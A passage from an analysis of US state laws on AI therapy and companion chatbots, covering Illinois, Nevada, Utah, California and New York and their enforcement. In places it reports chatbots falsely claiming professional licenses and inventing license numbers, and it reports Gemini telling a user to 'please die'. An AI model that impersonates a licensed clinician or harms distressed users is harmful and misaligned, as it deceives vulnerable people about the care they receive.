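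The state could also point to the bill's history. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), the bill as introduced, describes the general ban without mentioning AI, but the enacted ban contains the words "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence". This suggests that legislators wanted the general ban, as well as the rule for therapists, to apply to software. But the added words only make AI one means of providing therapy, and they don't turn every emotional conversation with an AI into therapy.

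OpenAI and Anthropic know that such conversations happen, since both have published estimates of how often they do. But the act defines therapy by what a service is "provided to" do, and knowing that people use a service for some purpose is different from providing it for that purpose.

AI companies have a weaker case than the bartender for saying they don't provide therapy, because they shape their assistants' replies. Anthropic trained Claude on invented relationship disputes so that it would side with the user less often. OpenAI had a model write notes about signs of danger for ChatGPT to use in later chats. A bartender who took a course on advising divorced customers and kept notes on them would start to look like a counselor. Companies therefore have a reason not to make their assistants safer for distressed people, since that work is also some of the best evidence that they provide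 a mental health service on purpose.

### The argument against

OpenAI would argue that it doesn't offer therapy. Section 20(a) makes it illegal to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy, and the word "otherwise" suggests that providing and advertising are both forms of offering. On this reading, a company breaks the law only if it presents its product as therapy, and OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an assistant for any task. A court could reject this reading because it makes the word "provide" nearly redundant.

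The act's purpose clause supports arguments on both sides. The stated purpose is to safeguard "individuals seeking therapy or psychotherapy services", which does not describe someone who asked for help with a spreadsheet and ended up talking about their marriage. But the clause also includes "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the unqualified providers that consumers need protection from, and that phrase fits a general-purpose assistant as well as a therapy app.

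The act also exempts self-help "materials" and educational "resources". ChatGPT is open to the public and OpenAI does not call it therapy, so the dispute would be about whether a conversation can count as either. An explanation of why panic makes people's hands tingle is much like a page from a health encyclopedia. Eight weeks of exercises tailored to one person's depression, with questions about how each one went, is much less like one. The exemption might therefore protect some ChatGPT conversations and not others.

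Relying on the exemption also has a drawback for the company, because the exemption is some evidence that the definition is as broad as it looks and that anything outside the listed exceptions needs a license. Legislators would have had little reason to exempt self-help books unless they thought the word "improve" might cover them.

Therapy apps are already testing how much their wording affects whether they count as providing therapy. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported that Earkick's website had called its chatbot "Your empathetic AI counselor" and then switched to "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, the company's chief executive, called parts of the Illinois law "very muddy" and kept the app available there. "We're not diagnosing," Stephan said, which addresses only one of the three verbs in the Illinois definition. Ash, an app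 sold as AI therapy, blocked users in Illinois instead. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* had predicted that some therapy products would try to rebrand as interactive self-help, though its writer had "no idea" where the line was.

The better argument is that the act does not cover an ordinary assistant. Read literally, "improve" would cover much of the wellness industry, human and digital. Orrick warned companies that employ human health coaches to check that the coaching does not count as therapy. Rinehart (2025) raised the same doubt about meditation apps and mood-tracking journals in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Nothing in the act's stated purpose suggests that legislators wanted to license all of these products and services. But a company's position gets weaker with every feature it builds for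 emotional support, and it would be very weak if the company advertised those features as treatment.

### What the act's backers and outside experts think it covers

Backers of the Illinois act mostly talked about deception, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is AI. The act's sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, spoke of AI that "pretends to be a licensed therapist" and of people in crisis who "unknowingly turned to AI for help", according to NewDEAL Leaders' *Illinois Representative Bob Morgan Regulates AI Use in Mental Health*.

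The state's social workers campaigned for the bill. Their professional association, NASW Illinois, warned that without it companies would keep marketing chatbots as mental health care. One of the association's examples of "real-world failures of AI in mental health care" was Google's Gemini, a general-purpose assistant that had told a user to "please die". The association evidently saw such assistants as part of the danger, even though its warning was about marketing.

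Mario Treto Jr., who heads the department that enforces the act, told Shastri that therapy "is more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, which he said AI cannot truly replicate. Treto meant this as a defense of the ban, but a company's lawyers could quote it to argue that a chatbot cannot provide therapy, and that a company can therefore break the law only by offering something as therapy when it isn't.

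Outside observers tend to think that the bans do not cover general-purpose assistants, or probably do not. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that the Illinois act stops companies from marketing AI as therapists but that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for similar conversations. Shastri reported that many of the state laws do not cover "generic chatbots like ChatGPT". Roetzel's *Understanding Illinois’ New Law on AI in Mental Health Therapy* (2025), a law firm's guide for providers, described the act as targeting online AI programs that make claims about what they offer. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* reported that Illinois had banned "AI tools like ChatGPT for providing therapy", but then described rules for health care providers and noted that the act does not penalize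 people who seek mental health answers from AI.

Rinehart was less sure and called general-purpose assistants a "regulatory blind spot". When someone asks ChatGPT about symptoms of depression and gets coping strategies and some comfort, the same conversation could be unlicensed medical advice, peer counseling, education or friendship. Licensing law treats these as separate activities, usually done by different people.

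### Nevada and the word "specifically"

Nevada's product ban depends partly on whether a person would need a license to provide the same care. Some conversations with an assistant meet that part of the test. For example, someone who assessed a stranger's phobia of spiders and then led them through gradual exposure would probably need a license. But the ban covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide such care, and the word "specifically" gives the maker of a general-purpose assistant a good defense.

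Lawyers have not all given the word "specifically" the same weight. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, explained the ban as covering systems "designed to provide" professional care. DLA Piper described systems "programmed to provide" it and left out "specifically". That omission makes the ban sound much broader, because an assistant learns from examples of many kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, and in a loose sense its maker has programmed it to handle all of them. The full wording requires training, instructions or a feature aimed at professional care. Teaching a model to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy for depression probably meets that requirement, but teaching Claude to disagree with users about their relationships probably doesn't, since advice columnists do the same without a license.

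Nevada's representation rule is easier for the provider of a general-purpose assistant to break. It prohibits any statement by a provider that "explicitly or implicitly indicates" that its system can give professional care. If a company ran an advertisement in which a woman recovers from depression by talking to its assistant every night, the state would have a good case, even if the advertisement never used the word "therapist" and the terms of service warned that the assistant is not a clinician. A post explaining how the company reduced dangerous replies to suicidal users would be much safer, unless it also claimed that the assistant performs as well as a psychologist.

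Nevada's self-help exemption offers little protection to a general-purpose assistant, because a product sold for every task is not obviously "meant to provide advice and guidance for self-help".

A company outside the 2025 law still has to consider older ones. Wilson Sonsini noted that Nevada, like most states, already prohibits practicing a licensed profession without a license, sometimes as a crime, and makes no exception for the use of AI. A prosecutor would presumably have to persuade a court that a company practices psychology when its software talks to someone.

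### Utah's reasonable person

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as a system that uses generative AI to hold conversations similar to the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The definition applies only if the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that the system can or will provide therapy or "help a user manage or treat mental health conditions".

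Utah's definition is the easiest of the three for a general-purpose assistant to meet. It doesn't require the system to have been built for therapy-like conversations, although Lopopolo described the law as covering chatbots that were. It also doesn't require the reasonable person to believe that the system provides therapy. Many sensible people would deny that ChatGPT is a therapist and still believe that it can help someone manage anxiety.

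The company's best argument is that the definition applies to a system as a whole, and most conversations with its assistant are about things like code, recipes and homework. The term "mental health chatbot" supports this reading. But the statute sets no minimum share of therapy-like conversations and has no self-help exemption. A general-purpose assistant also does far more than the scripted and referral tools that the law excludes.

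Some companies would lose significant advertising revenue if their assistants counted as mental health chatbots in Utah. The state limits how makers of these chatbots can use what people type to choose advertisements. The limit applies to anything the user tells the chatbot, so a company could not use a question about running shoes to choose a shoe advertisement.

The defense against claims of unlicensed practice, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, is for suppliers of mental health chatbots. A company that says its assistant isn't one can hardly rely on that defense.

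### Six cases

The table applies the three laws to six situations in which no licensed professional takes part. "Clear" means the law forbids the conduct in Illinois and Nevada, and that the law's duties apply in Utah.

| Situation | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user describes a panic attack | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable |
| A user asks the assistant to act as their therapist, and it agrees | Arguable | Unlikely | Arguable |
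| The assistant tells a user it is a licensed counselor | Arguable | Arguable, or clear if the company programmed the claim | Arguable |
| A user-made bot in the company's store is named "Therapist" | Arguable for the company | Arguable for the company | Clear for the bot, arguable who must comply |
| A therapy app runs on a general model | Clear for the app maker, unlikely for the model supplier | Clear for the app maker, unlikely for the model supplier | Clear for the app maker, with privacy duties for the model supplier |
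| The company adds a wellbeing mode | Arguable | Arguable | Clear if the company says it helps with a condition, otherwise arguable |

Suppose a user writes that their heart is pounding and they think they are dying. The assistant explains what a panic attack is, lists symptoms that need an ambulance and suggests breathing slowly. A leaflet in a doctor's waiting room contains the same advice, so the Illinois self-help exemption fits well, and nobody specifically programmed the assistant to treat panic. In Utah the outcome depends on the product as a whole, so one exchange has little effect.

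Suppose the user asks the assistant to be their therapist, and it agrees and leads weekly CBT sessions for depression. In Illinois this is much closer to treatment. By accepting the role, the assistant may also "purport to offer" therapy, so the company could lose the self-help exemption. The company would reply that the user proposed the arrangement and that it never offered such a service to the public. The act does not settle whether the assistant's words count as the company's. Nevada's product ban still depends on specific programming, and taking on a role at the user's request hardly indicates that the system is a real therapist. In Utah, many such transcripts would help show that the assistant holds therapy-like conversations.

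A false claim to a license is more serious. The Illinois act bans offering therapy rather than making that claim, but if a chatbot calls itself a licensed counselor and then starts counseling, the state has good evidence of an offer. Utah's law doesn't forbid the claim either, though a user who believed it would reasonably expect therapy. In Nevada, the company is liable for its system's claims only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to make them.

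How the claim arose therefore matters. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites gave false Pennsylvania medical license numbers when a reporter prompted them. The reporter picked a ready-made doctor character where possible and otherwise typed a description that would produce one. A company that supplies the character has done more to cause the false claim than one whose user wrote the description. Pennsylvania has no law specific to AI therapy, but it sued Character.AI under its medical licensing law after a character called "Emilie" posed as a psychiatrist to a state investigator, Lopopolo reported. A state could try the same approach against the maker of a general-purpose assistant.

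Some companies let users write instructions for a customized bot and publish it for others to use. A user in Chicago who publishes a bot called "Therapist", with instructions to treat anxiety, has plausibly offered therapy to the public, and the Illinois ban applies to individuals as well as companies. The company that lists and runs the bot may also have offered therapy, but this is less certain.

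Nevada's wording is less favourable to the company. The representation rule covers any "avatar or embodiment" that a provider's statements present as a therapist, although the company could argue that the user chose the name. The product ban applies to making available a system that "is specifically programmed" to give professional care. It does not specify who must have done the programming, and unlike the rule on what a system claims, it does not require knowledge. A company could therefore break the product ban because of instructions that a user wrote. In Utah, the name alone would lead a reasonable person to expect therapy, so the bot is covered if its conversations resemble therapy. It is unclear, however, whether the "supplier" is the company, the user or both.

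The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters on the service that presented themselves as psychologists and therapists. The states that investigated the company reported possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, but the announcement does not mention Illinois's therapy act. This omission is weak evidence about the act's scope, because a department other than the Attorney General's office enforces the act.

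The main difficulty with a therapy app is dividing responsibility. A startup might, for example, sell an "AI therapist" for anxiety and pay a larger company for access to its general model. The startup would break the Illinois ban because it offers therapy to the public, and Nevada's because it wrote the instructions that make the system a therapist.

The model supplier is in a much better position. In Illinois, it sells access to a business and offers no therapy to the public. The act forbids offering therapy "through the use of" AI, which suggests that the ban applies to the company that uses the model that way. In Nevada, the supplier does count as an "artificial intelligence provider", which includes anyone who provides an AI system. But it provides a general model, and the startup's instructions turn that model into something specifically programmed for care. The store is different because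 the company itself makes the finished bot available to the public. The supplier would lose much of its protection if it trained a special version of the model for the startup's patients or advertised the model as a ready-made therapist.

Utah lets a therapy app startup share users' health information with a contractor, such as its model supplier, when the chatbot needs it to work. Both companies must then follow federal health privacy and security rules, as if they were a health care provider and its data processor. The supplier thus takes on legal duties even if its own general-purpose assistant is not a mental health chatbot, and a company that makes both the model and the therapy app is responsible for both.

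In the last case, which assistant makers can most easily bring on themselves, a company adds a button marked "Wellbeing" that opens a mode with daily mood check-ins and CBT exercises. The company can no longer argue that it programmed the assistant only to answer questions in general. In Nevada, the dispute would then be about the mode's content. Breathing exercises for a stressful week at work probably need no license, while a program for panic disorder probably does, and the state's definition of care also includes preventing disorders. In Illinois, the company would have to rely on the self-help exemption and describe the mode very carefully, because it built the mode to improve mental health. In Utah, the mode would meet both parts of the definition if the company tells users that it helps them manage anxiety disorders and it talks with them the way a therapist would.

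According to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development, the April version of California's SB 903 would have let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients if the tool complied with health privacy law and was consistent with federal guidance for low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. Illinois and Nevada have no such exception, so a company that builds a careful program for panic disorder takes a greater legal risk there than one that offers vague tips on relaxation.

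## Companion-chatbot laws and the duty to respond to a crisis

Unlike the service bans, companion-chatbot laws let a system talk with people about loneliness, grief or suicide, and regulate how it behaves when it does. New York passed its law in May 2025 and California followed in October. By July 2026 twelve states had some law of this kind, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Some of the definitions are broad enough to cover a general-purpose assistant. The laws also require a response when a user mentions suicide, a requirement missing from the Illinois and Nevada acts.

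### California's SB 243

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and imposes duties on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. Eichen and Leong (2026) explained in *Chatbot laws* that the companion-chatbot laws all regulate the organization that offers the chatbot to the public, whichever company supplied the underlying model. A startup that builds a companion on OpenAI's model is therefore the operator of that companion, and OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT if ChatGPT counts as a companion.

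An operator must tell users that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Few adults who open ChatGPT would think so. If the operator "knows" a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take measures against sexual content. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported complaints that the reasonable-person test invites disputes and that companies can easily claim not to know who is a minor.

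The crisis protocol also protects adults. An operator may not let a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the law does not define. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many referrals it issued. That figure will not measure how many people called the hotline or how many suicidal users the system missed.

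Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law names no state agency to enforce it.

### New York's companion law

New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires an AI companion to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to the 988 line or another crisis service (text reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, 2025). It makes explicit a duty to detect that California's law implies, since an operator can't refer people it hasn't noticed.

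New York also requires more disclosure to adults. The operator must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that.

Only the state attorney general can sue under the New York law. Penalties are up to $15,000 per day and go to a suicide prevention fund. An operator that ran a companion without a protocol for 30 days could owe $450,000 even if nobody was harmed. Under California's SB 243, the operator would owe nothing for the same failure unless an injured person sued.

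### How the other states differ

The other states' laws mostly repeat this structure, with a few duties toward all users and more toward minors. They differ in how often the chatbot must remind users that it is AI (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, June 2026).

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
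| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

The crisis duties also vary. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend them to users who talk about harming others, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders. Oregon's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the most demanding protocol in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting the hotline number, the operator must have used "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the system intervenes further. The law doesn't specify what that intervention should be.

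Washington's law takes effect on the same day. For minors, it prohibits techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, such as excessive praise or prompting the user to come back for support. Injured users can sue in both states. Oregon offers them at least $1,000 per violation, while Washington relies on its consumer protection act, which lets a court increase actual damages up to threefold, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq.

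### Stricter rules for children

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter California bill on children and chatbots. According to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*, he said it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using such products. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, called "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

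GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but deletes operators' duties toward users they know are minors. Operators must instead either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, these include a one-hour limit per session, a two-hour limit per day, and no memory between conversations. Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. California laws usually take effect on January 1, so the old reminders for minors may lapse six months before the new ones begin.

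SB 1119 also comes close to a service ban for children. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is built for that purpose and subject to federal medical device and health privacy laws. They must also try to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Newsom signed these rules 20 days before he vetoed SB 903, the bill on AI in psychotherapy.

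If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator may choose either, although Lecher described this as a duty to alert parents. The duty to notify a parent is stronger once the operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed.

New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). From January 1, 2027, it prohibits twelve "unsafe" features in chatbots that minors use. A chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatter them, or encourage secrecy or self-harm. Two other prohibitions affect how it can respond to distress:

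- It may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response.
- It may not use information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal life that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The operator must also keep these features off for adults until it has checked their age. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough unless the attorney general's rules allow it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

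Gluck, who analyzes AI policy at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are vague and that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). For instance, the law prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions". If a teenager asks whether an essay is any good and the assistant replies "I think the ending is weak", that reply may violate the law.

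### Whether an assistant counts as a companion

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all give the "adaptive, human-like responses" that California's definition requires. The definition also requires a system to be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which depends on what the system can do rather than on what the company built it for. OpenAI has found that some users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which is evidence that it meets a social need for them.

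The definition then lists anthropomorphic (human-like) features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", but it introduces them with the word "including", so it is unclear whether they are requirements or only examples. If they are requirements, a company's choices about memory and personality matter a great deal. An assistant that forgets everything between conversations can hardly sustain a relationship, although a user might return to the same conversation for months, and the law doesn't define an "interaction". An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and brings it up a week later can sustain one much more easily. A human name, a warm voice or a choice of personalities makes an assistant more anthropomorphic.

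An assistant with both memory and a personality probably meets California's definition, though a company could reasonably argue that an assistant with neither does not. Gluck noted that the definition may capture multipurpose tools whose main function is not companionship, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* called the scope uncertain for general-purpose systems. OpenAI seems to expect the definition to cover ChatGPT, since it supported SB 1119, a law that uses the same definition and is named after a ChatGPT user.

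California's exclusions are unlikely to cover general-purpose assistants. They apply to a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical assistance. That excludes a bank's chatbot that answers questions about overdrafts, but not ChatGPT, which people use to talk about their marriages as well as to fix spreadsheets. The law also excludes voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

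New York's 2025 law is easier for an assistant to avoid. It covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human relationship by doing three things:

1. remembering past interactions and preferences to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
2. asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response;
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

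The word "and" joins the three criteria, so a system has to meet all of them. An assistant with memory meets the first, and many users lead it to meet the third. It is much less likely to meet the second. If a user writes that they failed an exam and the assistant asks how they feel, the question is arguably a direct response. But a message the app sends the next morning to ask whether they still feel ashamed is unprompted.

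New York also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. "Primarily" is much easier to meet than California's "only", so an ordinary assistant is probably outside the law. A company could lose the exclusion by advertising its assistant as someone to talk to. The California Broadband & Video Association called California's definition too broad and asked for New York's instead, according to an analysis of another chatbot bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Oregon's definition resembles New York's, but its exclusion covers only software that operates "solely" for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

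Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have the broadest general laws. Eichen and Leong described them as covering any public conversational AI service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. A general-purpose assistant probably fits that description, though its maker could argue that writing code or summarizing documents isn't simulating conversation. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws take effect on July 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

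New York's new children's law almost certainly covers general-purpose assistants. It applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, and does not mention relationships. It exempts tools for research or technical help only if they cannot respond on other topics, and ChatGPT plainly can.

### Opposite incentives

A service ban gives companies a reason to avoid appearing to treat anyone. Under the Illinois act, a feature that tracks a user's distress and responds with care could be evidence that the company provides a mental health service. A crisis duty requires part of that feature. A company that never looks for signs that a user may be suicidal is safer under the Illinois act, but it violates New York's companion law if that law covers its product.

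Crisis duties can also distort what companies build. SB 243 lets people sue over a missing referral but sets no penalty for an unnecessary one, so a cautious company will show the hotline number to many people who don't need it, as Grow Therapy's classifier did at first. Under New York's definition, a company can stay outside the 2025 law, and so avoid its crisis duty, by making sure its assistant never asks about feelings unprompted. California's definition is broader, so a company has less to gain from designing a colder assistant.

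Legislators evidently think the two kinds of law can coexist. Colorado and Rhode Island have passed both a service ban and a companion-chatbot law, which would make little sense if referring a suicidal user to a hotline counted as unlicensed therapy.

### One conversation under both sets of rules

Suppose an adult asks an assistant to shorten a cover letter, then adds that the letter hardly matters because they have been thinking about killing themselves. Assume the assistant counts as a companion under California and New York law.

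An assistant must recognize that a user has expressed a crisis before it can respond. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect such statements, and California requires a referral in response to them. Illinois's ban on detecting emotions does not prevent this, because it applies to licensed professionals and not to the makers of assistants.

The assistant then gives the user the 988 crisis line number and urges them to call or to tell someone they trust. This response is consistent with both the companion-chatbot laws and the therapy bans. A teacher or friend would do the same without a license, and the referral directs the person toward professional care. The Illinois act has no express exception for crisis responses, but it would be perverse to read a law meant to protect people in distress as forbidding this response.

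Suppose the user doesn't want to call a crisis line and keeps talking. The assistant could repeat the number, or it could ask whether they have a plan, help them put dangerous items out of reach and work through reasons to stay alive. Oregon's law will push companies toward the fuller response because it requires clinical expertise in deciding what happens after the first referral. But that response looks more like treatment, especially if the assistant repeats it daily for a month. Illinois could argue that the company is providing a service to "improve" the user's mental health, and Nevada could argue that the company specifically programmed the system to do what clinicians do. Neither argument is strong for a single emergency, but a company's lawyers might still prefer that the assistant repeat the number and stop.

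Complying with a crisis law is also no defense to a claim of unlicensed therapy. SB 243 states that its duties add to those in other laws.

The conflict is greater when a licensed therapist is involved. An Illinois counselor who gave a client a chatbot that checks for suicidal thoughts would probably be letting AI detect the client's mental state, which the act forbids. The same detection is legal when a company offers an assistant without a clinician. SB 903 could have created a similar conflict within California, because a clinic whose chatbot counted as a companion would have had to refer suicidal patients to a crisis line despite the bill's limits on letting AI detect emotions or judge urgency.

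The answer changes again if the user is a minor. Suppose a 15-year-old in New York returns two days later, in January 2027, to ask for help with algebra. An assistant that remembered the earlier conversation could watch more closely for signs of danger, which is the purpose of the safety notes that OpenAI has a model write for ChatGPT. California's SB 1119 allows this, because its limits on memory do not apply to information needed to keep a child safe. New York's law has no such exception, so using what the child said two days earlier would arguably count as a prohibited "unsafe" feature. The attorney general could clarify by rule whether the prohibition covers safety monitoring.

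## Who enforces the bans, and what limits them

New York's attorney general, whose office regularly sues large companies, enforces that state's chatbot laws. Illinois and Nevada leave enforcement of their therapy bans to agencies that mostly deal with licensed professionals and health facilities. As of December 2026, neither state appears to have announced a fine or an order under its therapy law, against a general-purpose assistant or anyone else. Agencies often keep investigations confidential, so some may be under way. The states that have publicly pursued companies over fake AI therapists have used older laws about medical licenses and deceptive business practices.

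### How a case would proceed in Illinois

IDFPR could investigate an app sold as an AI therapist if, for example, a man in Chicago complained that it told him to stop taking his antidepressants. The department could also act without a complaint, because the Illinois act lets it investigate any "actual, alleged, or suspected violation". An investigator could open an account, describe some symptoms and save the conversation.

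If the evidence looks strong, the department must hold a hearing before imposing a penalty. The company could argue there that its app is self-help, or that it never offered therapy in Illinois. The department then decides the case and sets the penalty, up to $10,000 per violation. The company has 60 days to pay. The order has the force of a court judgment, so the state can collect the money without proving its case again. The company could presumably ask a court to review the decision.

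The act requires a company that breaks it to pay a penalty but sets no minimum. The department's fines in other fields can be small. IDFPR's *May 2026 Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists a $250 fine for practicing dentistry without a license. It also lists an order telling a company to stop distributing wholesale drugs without a license. The therapy act mentions penalties but no such orders. If an app maker kept paying its fines and stayed open, the department might need to use its powers under other licensing laws to shut the app down.

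The man in Chicago also can't sue under the act. He could bring an ordinary injury claim, but he would have to show that the advice harmed him.

### Nevada's lawsuits and the boards' limited reach

Nevada's Division of Public and Behavioral Health, by contrast, has to sue to collect a penalty, which takes more work than holding its own hearing. A health agency with a small legal budget may hesitate to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a court decision would be more useful to other states and companies than a department's fine, because a judge would have to explain what "specifically programmed" means.

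Licensing boards have much more power over the people they license than over anyone else. A board can take away a counselor's livelihood by suspending their license for letting a chatbot treat clients, but it can't use that penalty against OpenAI, which has no counseling license.

In California, for example, the executive officer of the Board of Behavioral Sciences can fine an unlicensed practitioner up to $5,000, according to the board. The board can also order someone who advertises without a license to stop and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. With the approval of the state's director of consumer affairs, it can ask a court for an injunction. These powers existed before any law on AI therapy, so a board that believed a chatbot was practicing counseling could already have tried to use them.

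The Board had received only "a few" complaints about AI in the year before May 2026. The three it described all concerned licensed therapists. One used AI to write notes after the client refused consent, another accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI system, and a third used AI to guide a session. Boards learn about problems mainly through complaints, and a person who is unhappy with ChatGPT probably wouldn't think to complain to the board that licenses marriage counselors.

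It's also unclear which board should act. A chatbot that treats depression without claiming to be a particular kind of professional could fall under California's medical board, its psychology board, its nursing board or the Board of Behavioral Sciences. The Board of Behavioral Sciences raised this problem in its analysis of SB 903, the bill that Newsom vetoed. It expected the bill to add about 150 complaints a year about its own licensees, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It could not estimate the cost of pursuing employers or chatbots.

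### What a maximum fine would cost a company

Suppose an AI therapy app charges $20 a month and has 1,000 users in Illinois, who each have 20 conversations with it a year. Its yearly revenue in the state is $240,000. The table gives the largest possible penalty for that year under four ways of counting violations, and the penalty if its users were in Nevada instead.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Illinois maximum | Nevada maximum |
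|---|---|---|---|
| Offering the app at all | 1 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Each day the app is available | 365 | $3.65 million | $5.475 million |
| Each user | 1,000 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Each conversation | 20,000 | $200 million | $300 million |

If offering the app is a single violation, the Illinois fine equals about two weeks of revenue, and the company may pay it and keep offering the app. If each user counts as a separate violation, the fine is more than 40 times the app's yearly revenue, and the company closes.

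The Illinois act can be read to make treating a thousand people either one offense or a thousand. It forbids offering therapy "to the public", which suggests one continuing offense, but it defines therapy as services for "an individual's" mental health, which suggests a separate offense for each person. Courts often resolve doubts about a penalty law in favor of the accused, so the state should not count on the larger penalties.

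The maximum fine for the maker of a general-purpose assistant could be trivial or absurdly large, depending on how violations are counted. If 500,000 people in Illinois discussed their mental health with one assistant, and each person counted as a $10,000 violation, the maximum would be $5 billion. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to states, and a $10,000 penalty for a harmless chat about exam nerves would be hard to defend. IDFPR must also consider how much harm a violation caused. A large company probably has more to fear from a finding that it broke the law than from the fine, because lawyers for injured users would quote the finding in lawsuits.

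### The complaint sent to every state

In June 2025, two months before the Illinois act took effect, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer groups, and 21 other organizations asked regulators to use existing laws. They sent a complaint to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state and Washington, D.C., and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) accused Character.AI and Meta, whose AI Studio also lets users create characters, of hosting bots that posed as licensed therapists.

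The groups had tested the bots. Character.AI's most popular therapist character, with 46 million interactions, said it held two counseling credentials but that professional ethics prevented it from giving its license number. A character on Meta's service claimed licenses in Washington, New York and Maryland, and then in 33 other jurisdictions. Both promised confidentiality, although the companies' privacy policies allowed them to use the conversations for purposes such as marketing.

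In the most useful test of who was responsible for the claims, the groups made their own "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI and wrote in its description that it was unlicensed. The character still told a user that it was licensed in North Carolina and gave a license number that matched no one in the state board's online directory. The company can't easily blame the user who made the character for that claim. The test also shows how a false claim can arise without anyone intending it, which would help the company under Nevada's "knowingly" requirement.

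The Consumer Federation of America accused no general-purpose assistant and used ChatGPT as a contrast, noting that ChatGPT did not claim a psychiatric license or promise confidentiality in the same way. It also pointed out that Character.AI already blocked some characters, including Superman and Adolf Hitler, and could block licensed-therapist characters too.

Two months later Texas opened an investigation of the same two companies, and in 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI. The groups had asked for actions like these, but regulators may have acted on journalists' reports of fake therapist bots, which came out before the complaint. No other licensing board appears to have sued a chatbot company since. Ben Winters, the Consumer Federation of America's director of AI and privacy, hoped in *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* that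 the Pennsylvania suit would be "the first in a long line" of such actions.

The FTC began a broader inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The FTC issued the orders to study the industry and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

### Three states and Character.AI

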